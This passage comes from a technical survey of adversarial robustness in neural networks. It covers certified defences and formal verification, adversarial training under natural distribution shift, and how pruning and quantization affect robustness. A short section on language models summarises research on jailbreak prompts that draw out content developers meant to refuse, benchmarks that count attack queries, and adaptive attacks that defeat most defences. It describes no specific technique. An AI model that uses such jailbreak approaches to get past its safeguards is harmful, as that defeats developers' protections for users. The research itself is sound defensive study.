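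Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from votes. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a procedure in which votes on a first batch of noisy copies determine the winning class, and votes on a separate batch give a lower limit on its probability at a chosen confidence level. Using the same votes for both steps would tend to overestimate that probability, because the winning class may have gained some of its votes by chance. If 990 of 1,000 votes in the second batch agree, the lower limit on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.976, and the certified radius shrinks from 1.16 to about 0.99.

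The number of votes also limits the radius anyone can certify. The table shows the radius for a unanimous vote, with $\sigma=0.5$ and 99.9% confidence.

| Model runs | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Here adversarial robustness conflicts with limits on time and energy. A robot that has time to run its network only once per camera frame can't run it 1,000 times and take a vote, and a smaller, faster network may give less consistent votes.

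On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, which required more noise, they certified 12% of images and clean accuracy was 44%. These radii are small for images of this size. A change of length 1.0 is enough to alter 1,000 input numbers by 8 brightness levels each, but an ImageNet-sized picture has about 150,000 numbers. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 levels, the usual one for ImageNet, can change all of them and produce an alteration with an $L_2$ length of about 6, so the certificates guarantee nothing against that attacker.

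### What formal verification can handle

Other verifiers analyze the network's calculations directly, without added noise or voting. Given enough time, exact methods always determine whether a harmful alteration exists. Conservative methods either prove that an image is robust or reach no conclusion, even for some images that are robust.

One common conservative method computes the range of values that each unit in the network can take. If a pixel can lie between 112 and 128, the verifier works out the resulting ranges layer by layer, up to the class scores. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The simplest version tends to produce ranges that are too wide because it does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose two units both carry the same number, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next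 layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the verifier computes a range from −2 to 2. Over many layers, this excess width can exceed the difference between the class scores.

According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods in 2019 could handle networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, and no verifier of either kind worked on full ImageNet classifiers. The usual test problems are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network, as other recent work does, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The budget for the reduced ImageNet is a single brightness level. Such certificates are realistic for small classifiers with a precisely stated budget, but out of reach for large general-purpose models. They also hold only for the function that the verifier analysed, so a 4-bit version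 of a model needs its own certificate.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the defences available for deployed models that handle both images and text, and concludes that none satisfactorily combines scalability, proofs and practical robustness.

### Language models

Attacks on language models don't fit the formula with a budget $\epsilon$, because the number of altered characters doesn't reliably indicate whether the right answer has changed. Changing a pixel by one level leaves a photograph practically the same, but text has no equally small change. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewording can preserve it.

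Attacks often have no original input to stay close to, either. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) studies attacks in which a user designs a whole prompt to obtain content that the developer wanted the model to refuse. The permitted inputs are then all the texts the model accepts. Success is also harder to count, because someone has to decide whether an answer is objectionable. A judge's mistakes directly affect the reported success rate, so Robey compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts.

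Success also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from each refusal, which raises the chance, but some requests may fail every time, which lowers it. A success rate without the number of attempts is therefore about as uninformative as a robust accuracy without a budget. JailbreakBench, a benchmark in Robey's thesis, reports the average number of queries next to the success rate.

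For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker's computation, since slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defence more robust. That is right when the attacker has a copy of the model. When the model runs on a company's servers, the company can limit the number of attempts by counting requests and closing accounts, though people with several accounts can make more.

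Language-model defences seem to be failing as image defences did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the defences they examined.

### The dispute over norm budgets

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers resemble the one in the formula. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it, and has no reason to keep the change invisible. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, redraw it or try another picture. Such attackers seldom care whether the result lies within 8 brightness levels of an original, as long as it serves their purpose. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security benefit to specify who the attacker is and what that attacker can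 do.

One reply is that a test with a small budget sets a minimum standard. Most attackers who can redraw a picture can also change its pixels slightly, so a model that fails under slight changes will fail against them too. This is a reason to reject models that fail the test, but not to trust those that pass, because robustness to one set of changes often doesn't carry over to others. Athalye and colleagues note that $L_\infty$ adversarial training gives only limited protection under other distance measures, and Mądry and colleagues themselves called for better notions of similarity between images.

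The other reply is that these attacks are useful for studying networks, regardless of who the real attackers are. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use them to measure where a network's decision boundaries lie, which random noise rarely reveals. RobustBench lists other benefits, such as networks that transfer better to new tasks or are easier to interpret. A simple, fixed budget also made it possible to discover that many defences didn't work. With a vaguer description of the attacker, the designers of those defences could more easily have explained the failures away.

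Both replies are better reasons to do the research than to deploy an adversarially trained model. Such a model is usually somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. If attackers would simply use a different picture, a company that deploys it gives up that accuracy to guard against an attack that nobody makes. The trade makes more sense where tiny changes are the attacker's best option, for example because a person also looks at the image and would notice anything larger.

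## Image classifiers tested on both natural shift and attack

Researchers have tested the same networks on both adversarial attacks and natural shifts, such as fog, new backgrounds and unfamiliar viewpoints, to see how adversarial training affects performance on the latter. It helps with some natural shifts and hurts with others. Part of the harm occurs because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images.

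### The same architecture trained both ways

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet classifiers. For several architectures, they compared an ordinary network with one they had adversarially trained against an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 brightness levels. The table gives the ordinary network's number first. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Swin-B and ViT-B are transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another.

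| Test | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 → 66.1 | 84.3 → 78.1 | 83.4 → 76.8 | 75.8 → 73.4 |
| ObjectNet (household scenes) | 17.9 → 9.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 13.2 → 12.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons) | 35.4 → 40.3 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
| ImageNet-C (100 minus mCE) | 23.3 → 15.3 | 55.4 → 40.7 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 34.3 → 36.6 |

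All four networks got better at recognizing paintings and cartoons but worse on ObjectNet. Liu and colleagues think adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. This helps when an artist has changed the texture, but not when someone photographs a chair from above.

They describe the trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness as inherent to a given architecture, but ViT is an exception in their results. With adversarial training, ViT-B's average score across ten test sets, including the original ImageNet one, rose from 35.8 to 39.1. They suggest that the adversarial examples served as extra training data for an architecture that needs a lot of it. In line with this, pretraining ViT-B on a larger collection of 14 million images, without adversarial examples, raised its average to 51.9.

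Adversarial training lowered the natural average of most architectures, but among adversarially trained models, better architectures score higher on both natural shift and attack. With adversarial training, ResNet-50 has 34.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and a natural average of 30.2, while Swin-L has 62.3% and 44.7. Someone who compared only adversarially trained models could therefore conclude that the two kinds of robustness increase together.

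Differences in clean accuracy also complicate the comparison. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-152's accuracy on ObjectNet from 20.0% to 13.0%, but it also reduced its clean accuracy from 78.2% to 72.4%. The adversarially trained network is about as good on ObjectNet as VGG-19, an older network with ordinary training and similar clean accuracy (72.2%), which scores 13.4%. Among more accurate networks, some of the loss remains even when clean accuracy is similar. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B with 77.1% clean accuracy scores 16.5% on ObjectNet, while an ordinary ResNet-101 with 77.3% scores 19.1%.

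Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which corrects for clean accuracy, on two sets of video clips. Their test takes a frame that a network should recognize and scores the network on the worst of the neighbouring frames, up to ten on either side. This resembles the adversarial formula, with nearby frames in place of small pixel changes. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames, respectively, than those without adversarial training. Their accuracy fell less between the original and worst frames, but it was lower to begin with. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, one adversarially trained network had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

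### Reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues proved for linear models that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, then tested for the effect in real networks. They compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks. The adversarially trained classifiers were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models, with each architecture trained under the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms at five budgets per norm. The budgets ran from 0.25 to 5 for $L_2$ and from half a brightness level to 8 levels for $L_\infty$.

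Moayeri and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, whose photographs were taken in people's homes and lack the usual backgrounds and viewpoints. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for these networks, while the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy stayed roughly constant. They conclude that adversarial training does harm only when a shift breaks spurious correlations, and that corruptions like blur leave those correlations intact because they affect the object and the background equally.

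This is the weakest of their experiments. A less accurate network tends to have a lower ratio on ObjectNet regardless of how it was trained. In Liu and colleagues' data, the ratio is 0.26 for the ordinary ResNet-152, 0.18 for the adversarially trained one and 0.19 for the ordinary VGG-19. Moayeri and colleagues also used only ImageNet-C's noise, blur and digital corruptions, leaving out the weather group, which includes fog.

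The other four benchmarks measure reliance on backgrounds more directly. Two of them, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark which parts of each picture belong to the object or are otherwise essential to the class. The researchers added noise either to those parts or to the rest and compared how much accuracy fell. A network that relies on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise covers the object. As the budget grew, this difference shrank on both benchmarks under $L_2$ training. Under $L_\infty$ training, it shrank on RIVAL10 (10 broad classes) but not on Salient ImageNet-1M (1,000 classes).

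ImageNet-9 contains objects pasted onto new backgrounds, which come from another picture of the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten $L_2$-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten $L_\infty$-trained ones did. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds changed from same-class to random-class, and the ResNet-50 trained with an $L_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

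In Waterbirds, the fifth benchmark, 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. The researchers trained only a new final layer for each network, then compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten $L_2$-trained networks had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary ones, as did six of the ten $L_\infty$-trained networks.

Lower clean accuracy could explain some of these gaps, because a network that recognizes objects less well may have to depend more on context. But it can't easily explain the difference between the norms, because the paired networks have similar clean accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 with an $L_2$ budget of 3 has 62.8% clean accuracy, and the one with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 levels has 63.9%. The evidence that $L_2$ training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore good. The evidence for $L_\infty$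 training is mixed, and in tests on a wider ResNet some $L_\infty$ budgets seemed to reduce that reliance, which the linear theory doesn't explain.

### A spurious feature that helps under attack

If adversarial training makes networks use spurious features, those features may protect against attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green, and giving the remaining images the wrong tint for their class. In the strongest version, 95% of images had the tint that matched their class. They trained ResNet-18s normally and attacked them on test images tinted in the same proportions.

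Networks trained with a more reliable tint had higher clean accuracy, as expected, since the tint narrows ten classes to five. Their accuracy advantage under attack was up to four times as large as on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, about 64 brightness levels, so an attacker limited to changes of 8 levels could remove only an eighth of it. The experiment also worked with changes in brightness.

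Tints are artificial, but backgrounds gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9, once with backgrounds from the right class and once with random backgrounds, and tested each network on the same kind of pictures it was fine-tuned on. Informative backgrounds raised accuracy in every case, and nearly always raised it more under attack than on clean pictures. A developer who tested only on familiar backgrounds would see a more robust network and discover its dependence on them only when the backgrounds changed.

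### Fine detail and broad patterns

Fog and noise both degrade a photograph, yet adversarial training helps with noise and hurts with fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the difference through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of image $X$, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, then

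$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

is the share of the corruption that consists of fine detail. It is high for random noise and low for fog and changes in contrast.

Yin and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time and with the same $L_2$ norm, and recorded the error rate for each. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. With noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network.

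Filtering fine detail out of the input made a network better at classifying images with noise or blur but worse with fog or contrast changes, the same pattern that adversarial training produces. This supports the idea that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, which an attacker can easily alter, and depend more on broad patterns, which fog alters.

Yin and colleagues found a limit to the frequency explanation. When they trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the network became more robust to single low-frequency waves. Fog darkens and lightens an image in a structured way that random noise doesn't reproduce, even when the average strength at each frequency is the same. Frequency therefore describes the corruptions on which adversarial training lowers accuracy, but it's a poor guide to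 what training would restore it. Training on a varied set of ordinary image changes, called AutoAugment, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

### Attacks on shifted images

These experiments measure accuracy under shift and under attack separately, but a deployed classifier may face both at once, such as an attack on a foggy day. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked images that were already shifted. They tested 706 models, nearly all for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with 15 corruptions at five severities and four natural shifts per dataset. AutoAttack would have taken too long for this many tests, so they used an attack that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

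Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained under the $L_\infty$ norm and 27 points for ImageNet models. The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 models. CARD-Deck led RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corrupted images, and the other three were trained adversarially.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on shifted images |
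|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| WideResNet-70-16, synthetic training data | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| PreActResNet-18, fast adversarial training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

CARD-Deck is the best of the four on shifted images but has almost no resistance to attack, so robustness to corruption doesn't imply robustness to attack. Among adversarially trained models, robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts robust accuracy on shifted images well. A linear fit explains over 90% of the variation for most dataset shifts, though less for fog, contrast and noise. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of robust accuracy under shift. Some methods lost more robust accuracy than expected, including one that lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for the average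 model.

Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most under shift. This is true in percentage points but not as a proportion. The WideResNet keeps 63% of its robust accuracy, while the PreActResNet keeps 58%.

They also extend the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images. Under $L_\infty$ attack, it would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. They conclude that existing methods are unlikely to be enough. That may be right, but these ceilings depend on drawing the lines in plain percentages. On the stretched scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy, any rising line reaches 100% on shifted images when the model is perfect on ordinary ones. For a model with 99% robust accuracy on ordinary images, a line through the WideResNet and the PreActResNet predicts 64% under shift in plain percentages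 and 88% on the stretched scale. No CIFAR-10 model trained under the $L_\infty$ norm had robust accuracy above 71%, so we can't tell from the data which prediction is better.

Changing the attack often hurt robustness as much as changing the images did. Robust accuracy under the training attack predicted robustness to larger perturbation budgets and other norms fairly well. On CIFAR-10, however, it barely predicted robustness to two attacks not defined by a norm, one of which bends the image slightly.

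### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Most of these networks learned only or mainly from attacked images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) instead used attacked images to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images. Their method, AdvProp, trains on each clean image together with an attacked copy and adds the two losses.

Earlier attempts to train on both clean and attacked images had usually lowered accuracy on large datasets. Xie and colleagues attributed this to batch normalization, a step inside many networks that rescales features by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so a mean and spread computed over both fit neither well. Their method, AdvProp, uses separate normalization layers for each kind of image and shares all the other weights.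 After training, developers discard the normalization layers for attacked images.

The gains were largest on shifted data. For EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2% on ImageNet and from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, while mean corruption error fell from 59.4% to 52.9%. Small networks gained at most 0.4 points on ImageNet. Conventional adversarial training had lowered the accuracy of the smaller EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%, but these gains show that training on adversarial examples doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports gains of similar size for a ResNet-50, including 6.0 points on ImageNet-R.

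AdvProp is good evidence that training on attacked images can improve natural robustness. It is weaker evidence against a trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness, because the method aimed to improve accuracy, and the only normalization layers the finished network uses are those trained on clean images. The network may therefore not withstand attacks, even though it was trained on attacked images.

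Robey and co-authors developed model-based robust training, which instead changes the set of permitted alterations. Developers first train a generator that can, for example, add varying amounts of snow to a clear photograph. During the classifier's training, an algorithm searches for the snow that causes the largest loss, and the classifier learns from the result. This keeps the worst-case formula but applies it to a natural change, so the classifier trains on the shift it will meet. Building the generator requires examples of that shift.

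### When adversarial training helps and when it harms

The norm determines how an attacker spreads a perturbation over features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied this for linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the training data, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and compared the two on data where the spurious feature was useless. Perturbations in the $L_2$ norm gave no consistent benefit. Perturbations in the $L_\infty$ norm improved accuracy on that data when the spurious correlation was moderate, and when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly.

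A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose the core feature averages 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The spurious feature is equally strong but matches the label in only 70% of examples, so its average is $0.7-0.3=0.4$. An $L_\infty$ perturbation of 0.1 reduces both averages by 0.1, which is 10% of the core signal but 25% of the spurious one, so the second classifier will rely less on the spurious feature. If the spurious feature instead matches in 95% of examples and is twice as strong, its average is 1.8, the perturbation removes under 6% of it, and the second classifier relies on it more. An $L_2$ perturbation concentrates on the feature with the larger weight, which is the core feature in the first case, so the spurious one keeps more of its signal.

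This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that scale decides the outcome under $L_\infty$ training. They explain their two noise tests similarly. With 10 very different classes, backgrounds differ a lot and are hard for an attacker to fake. With 1,000 classes, a small change can make a background resemble that of a neighbouring class, so the background offers less protection. But nobody has measured the scale of "background" in real photographs, and Wang and colleagues tested their predictions only on artificial data with two features. They found the same pattern when they perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does.

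The size of the harm depends on the training budget. In Moayeri and colleagues' networks, the background gaps grew almost steadily with the budget. A ResNet-50 trained with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25 lost less than two points of clean accuracy, and one trained with a budget of 5 lost almost twenty. Whether the learned features help depends on the type of shift. Ignoring fine detail helps with noise and paintings, but relying on broad patterns and backgrounds hurts in fog or in a home kitchen.

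### How far the results apply to newer models

The newest architectures in these experiments date from about 2022, and the largest network that Liu and colleagues tested has about 290 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the largest model in VLM-RobustBench. The percentages are specific to classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The backgrounds these classifiers rely on are probably specific to them too, since a training set of billions of web images contains far more cows away from grass.

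More training data also affects natural and adversarial robustness differently. The collection of 14 million images improved the natural robustness of every architecture that Liu and colleagues tried it on. Its effect on ordinary networks under attack was inconsistent, since ViT became more robust and Swin became less so. Recent models' strong results on natural shifts are therefore no reason to expect them to resist attack.

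Adversarially training a model that already handles natural shift well doesn't necessarily produce one that is strong against both shift and attack. Liu and colleagues tried this with CLIP's image encoder. The resulting ViT-B had 69.0% clean accuracy and 42.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.7% and 49.7% for the same architecture trained from scratch. They think adversarial training had to rebuild the encoder once it was separated from the text it had learned with. Jia and colleagues' more recent tests of adversarially trained CLIP models suggest the same conclusion.

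## Image classifiers before and after compression

The comparisons so far used full-size networks, but phones, cameras and robots often run a pruned, quantized or distilled version. Researchers measure the effect of compression by testing a network and its compressed versions on the same shifted or attacked images. Pruning tends to do more harm than 8-bit quantization, but results vary with the pruning method, the amount removed and the training that follows. Results under attack also depend on whether the attack works properly on the compressed network.

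### Losses that average accuracy hides

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times at each of several pruning levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They also quantized ordinary networks after training. With 30 networks per setting, they could test whether compression changed a class's accuracy relative to the overall average by more than the normal variation between training runs. They then listed the images for which compression changed the most common prediction among the 30 networks.

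| Build | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected, of 1,000 | Images with a new most common answer, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | | |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The significance threshold was 5%, so about 50 classes would pass by chance. The counts for 16-bit rounding and 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of harm, but those for 70% and 90% pruning are far higher than chance would produce. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning, but they compare 8-bit networks with 90% pruning, which reduces accuracy much more. The 30% pruned and 8-bit networks have the same accuracy, and in that comparison quantization affected more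 classes. Quantization also saves more memory, which is a better argument for it.

The affected images were hard even for the original networks, which correctly classified only 39.8% of those affected by 90% pruning. Volunteers examined a sample of images and found several objects in 59% of the affected ones and 40% of the others. They found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. In some cases, therefore, the answers before and after compression are both defensible, such as "paddle" and "canoe". But 44% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others, required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, and a changed answer is more likely to matter for these images.

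On clean images, the 90% pruned networks lost 5% of the original networks' accuracy. On corrupted images, they lost 8% when the brightness was changed and 40% under one type of noise.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how much of a network engineers can remove before it gets noticeably worse. They define the prune potential on a distribution $D$ as

$$P(D)=\max\{\,s:\ \mathrm{err}_s(D)-\mathrm{err}_0(D)\le 0.5\text{ points}\,\},$$

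where $\mathrm{err}_s$ is the error rate after removing a share $s$ of the weights and retraining. The table gives the potential on ordinary test images and the average over corruptions of medium severity.

| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

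VGG16 and WRN16-8 look equally easy to prune on ordinary images. On corrupted images, VGG16 has to keep 19% of its weights instead of 2%, nearly ten times as many, while WRN16-8 has to keep only about twice as many as it does on ordinary images. For ResNet-20, the share of weights that could be pruned fell almost to zero under some kinds of noise.

A network can have a potential of zero even if pruning does little harm, because the limit is strict. Losing one extra point under noise at every pruning level is enough. When Liebenwein and colleagues removed individual weights, pruning raised the average error on corrupted images by at most about 2 points more than the error on clean images. When they removed whole filters, the difference was at most about 3 points.

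Retraining on nine of the corruptions restored much of the potential on the others, but those came from the same four groups, so this is little evidence that retraining would help with a new kind of shift. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all where unexpected shifts may occur, but this advice doesn't help when a device can't hold the full network.

### Pruned networks that became more robust

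In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argued that losses in robustness after pruning come from unsuitable pruning methods. They applied six methods to five networks, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights, and compared the pruned and unpruned networks' accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Methods | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, gradual pruning | Prune after or during ordinary training, then adjust what is left | Lower, especially after heavy pruning |
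| Two rewinding methods | Train fully, prune, restart the training schedule, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Two initialization methods | Leave the weights at random values and search for ones whose removal improves accuracy | Higher still, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy |

One of the rewinding methods also returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training. One of the initialization methods also quantizes the network by reducing every surviving weight to one of two values. Both kinds are called lottery-ticket methods, after the idea that a large network contains a small one that happened to start with good values.

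CARD-Deck is a group of networks pruned with the lottery-ticket method. It reached 96.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 92.75% on corrupted ones, and it used less memory than the previous leader, a single ResNet-50. But it kept almost no accuracy under attack in the tests of shifted and attacked images, so the gains from lottery-ticket pruning are limited to natural robustness.

The choice of method can't explain the whole disagreement, because Liebenwein and colleagues kept the surviving weights and repeated the full training schedule after each round of pruning, as one of the two rewinding methods does. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, since Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over all corruptions instead of applying a half-point limit to each. The size of the original network may matter too. Heavily pruned networks from the initialization methods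 did better when the original was larger, and Liebenwein and colleagues' small ResNet-20 lost much more potential than the wide WRN16-8. But VGG16 isn't small, and it lost nearly as much as ResNet-20. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only some methods work. They add that their memory savings would require specialized hardware.

### The amount of compression and the training after it

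*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) compares pruning, distillation and quantization on Office-31, a set of about 4,000 pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital camera. The researchers trained ResNets on one source and tested them on the other two. The table averages the results over the three sources.

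| Network | Parameters | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 92.6% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.2 million | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-50 | 11.2 million | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 91.0% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-18, pruned | 4.5 million | 88.3% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-152, pruned | 4.5 million | 78.5% | 20.1% |

Pruning ResNet-50 by half lowered accuracy by 3 points on images from the familiar source and by 15 points on images from other sources. An ordinary ResNet-18 of the same size did better than the pruned network and as well as the distilled one. When the goal was a very small network, pruning ResNet-18 worked far better than pruning ResNet-152, the opposite of what the lottery-ticket results would suggest.

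The amount of training data may be the reason. Diffenderfer and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, while the smallest of Office-31's three training sets has about 450, which is not much for retraining a network that has lost 92% of its parameters. The distilled networks had an advantage here because they started as intact ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet.

Quantization to 8 bits needs no repair, and the networks trained on Amazon pictures lost only 1.2 points on average on the other two sources. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark of 26 models that estimate how many people are in a picture, also found that most corruptions did similar damage at 8 bits and at full precision. On one dataset, noise raised the average counting error by 49% at full precision and 51% at 8 bits, and snow raised it by 54% and 49%, respectively.

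With fewer bits the picture changes. *Recti-Q* gives these figures for DeiT-S, a small transformer, on ImageNet and on four severe corruptions (low contrast and three kinds of noise):

| Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

At 3 bits the network loses 6 points on clean images and 22 on corrupted ones. These corruptions are among the worst cases, so an average over all 15 would probably show a smaller gap. A ResNet-50 in the same study lost almost nothing at a nominal 4 bits, but its file only shrank from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, so most of its weights can't have been at 4 bits. *Recti-Q* adds a small trainable correction to the last layer, which increases the 4-bit network's size by about 1%. The correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost under low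 contrast, but less than half a point under each kind of noise.

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, report the most favourable results for compression. They applied 15 recipes built from 8-bit quantization, 50% pruning and clustering, which makes groups of weights share one value, to ResNet-50, VGG-19 and the small MobileNetV2. They measured mean corruption error relative to each original network, so a score below 100% is an improvement. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 69% of the compressed networks did at least as well as the original.

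Extra training may explain much of this. Most recipes include it, and those builds often improved on clean images too. The best ResNet-50 build raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 92.7%, which removed about 39% of the clean errors, but it removed only 23% of the errors on corrupted images. A fair comparison would give the original network the same extra training. Plain 8-bit conversion, the only recipe without extra training, was slightly worse than the original on average, at 105.5% on CIFAR-10 and 109.0% on CIFAR-100.

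The worst recipe trained the network with simulated rounding and then converted it to real 8-bit arithmetic. Average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 88.3% before the conversion and 73.5% after it, so testing only the simulated version would not have revealed the drop. Other recipes with the same final step lost almost no accuracy, so something probably went wrong in this conversion.

### Masked gradients in 8-bit networks

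Shen and colleagues also attacked their networks, and the 8-bit ones seemed almost unaffected. Under a strong gradient-based attack, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 0%, while its 8-bit version still scored 87.9%. On a test set of about 280 images, that is one fewer correct classification than without the attack. Some of the larger 8-bit networks scored higher under attack than on clean images, which can't happen if the attack is working, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged.

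Shen and colleagues attribute the 8-bit networks' apparent immunity to gradient masking, which rounding can cause by making the slope zero almost everywhere. Their software couldn't compute slopes through these networks at all. An attack that adds random black and white pixels, which needs no slopes, reduced accuracy to 44.8% for the 8-bit ResNet-18 and 31.7% for the original. For ResNet-152, the 8-bit version did worse than the original, at 58.7% against 65.1%.

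Masking can also make natural and adversarial results disagree. Da Silva and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark in which networks with fewer bits resisted attacks better but handled corruptions worse. One would expect this result if rounding both damaged the networks and obstructed the attacks, but the result doesn't prove that it did.

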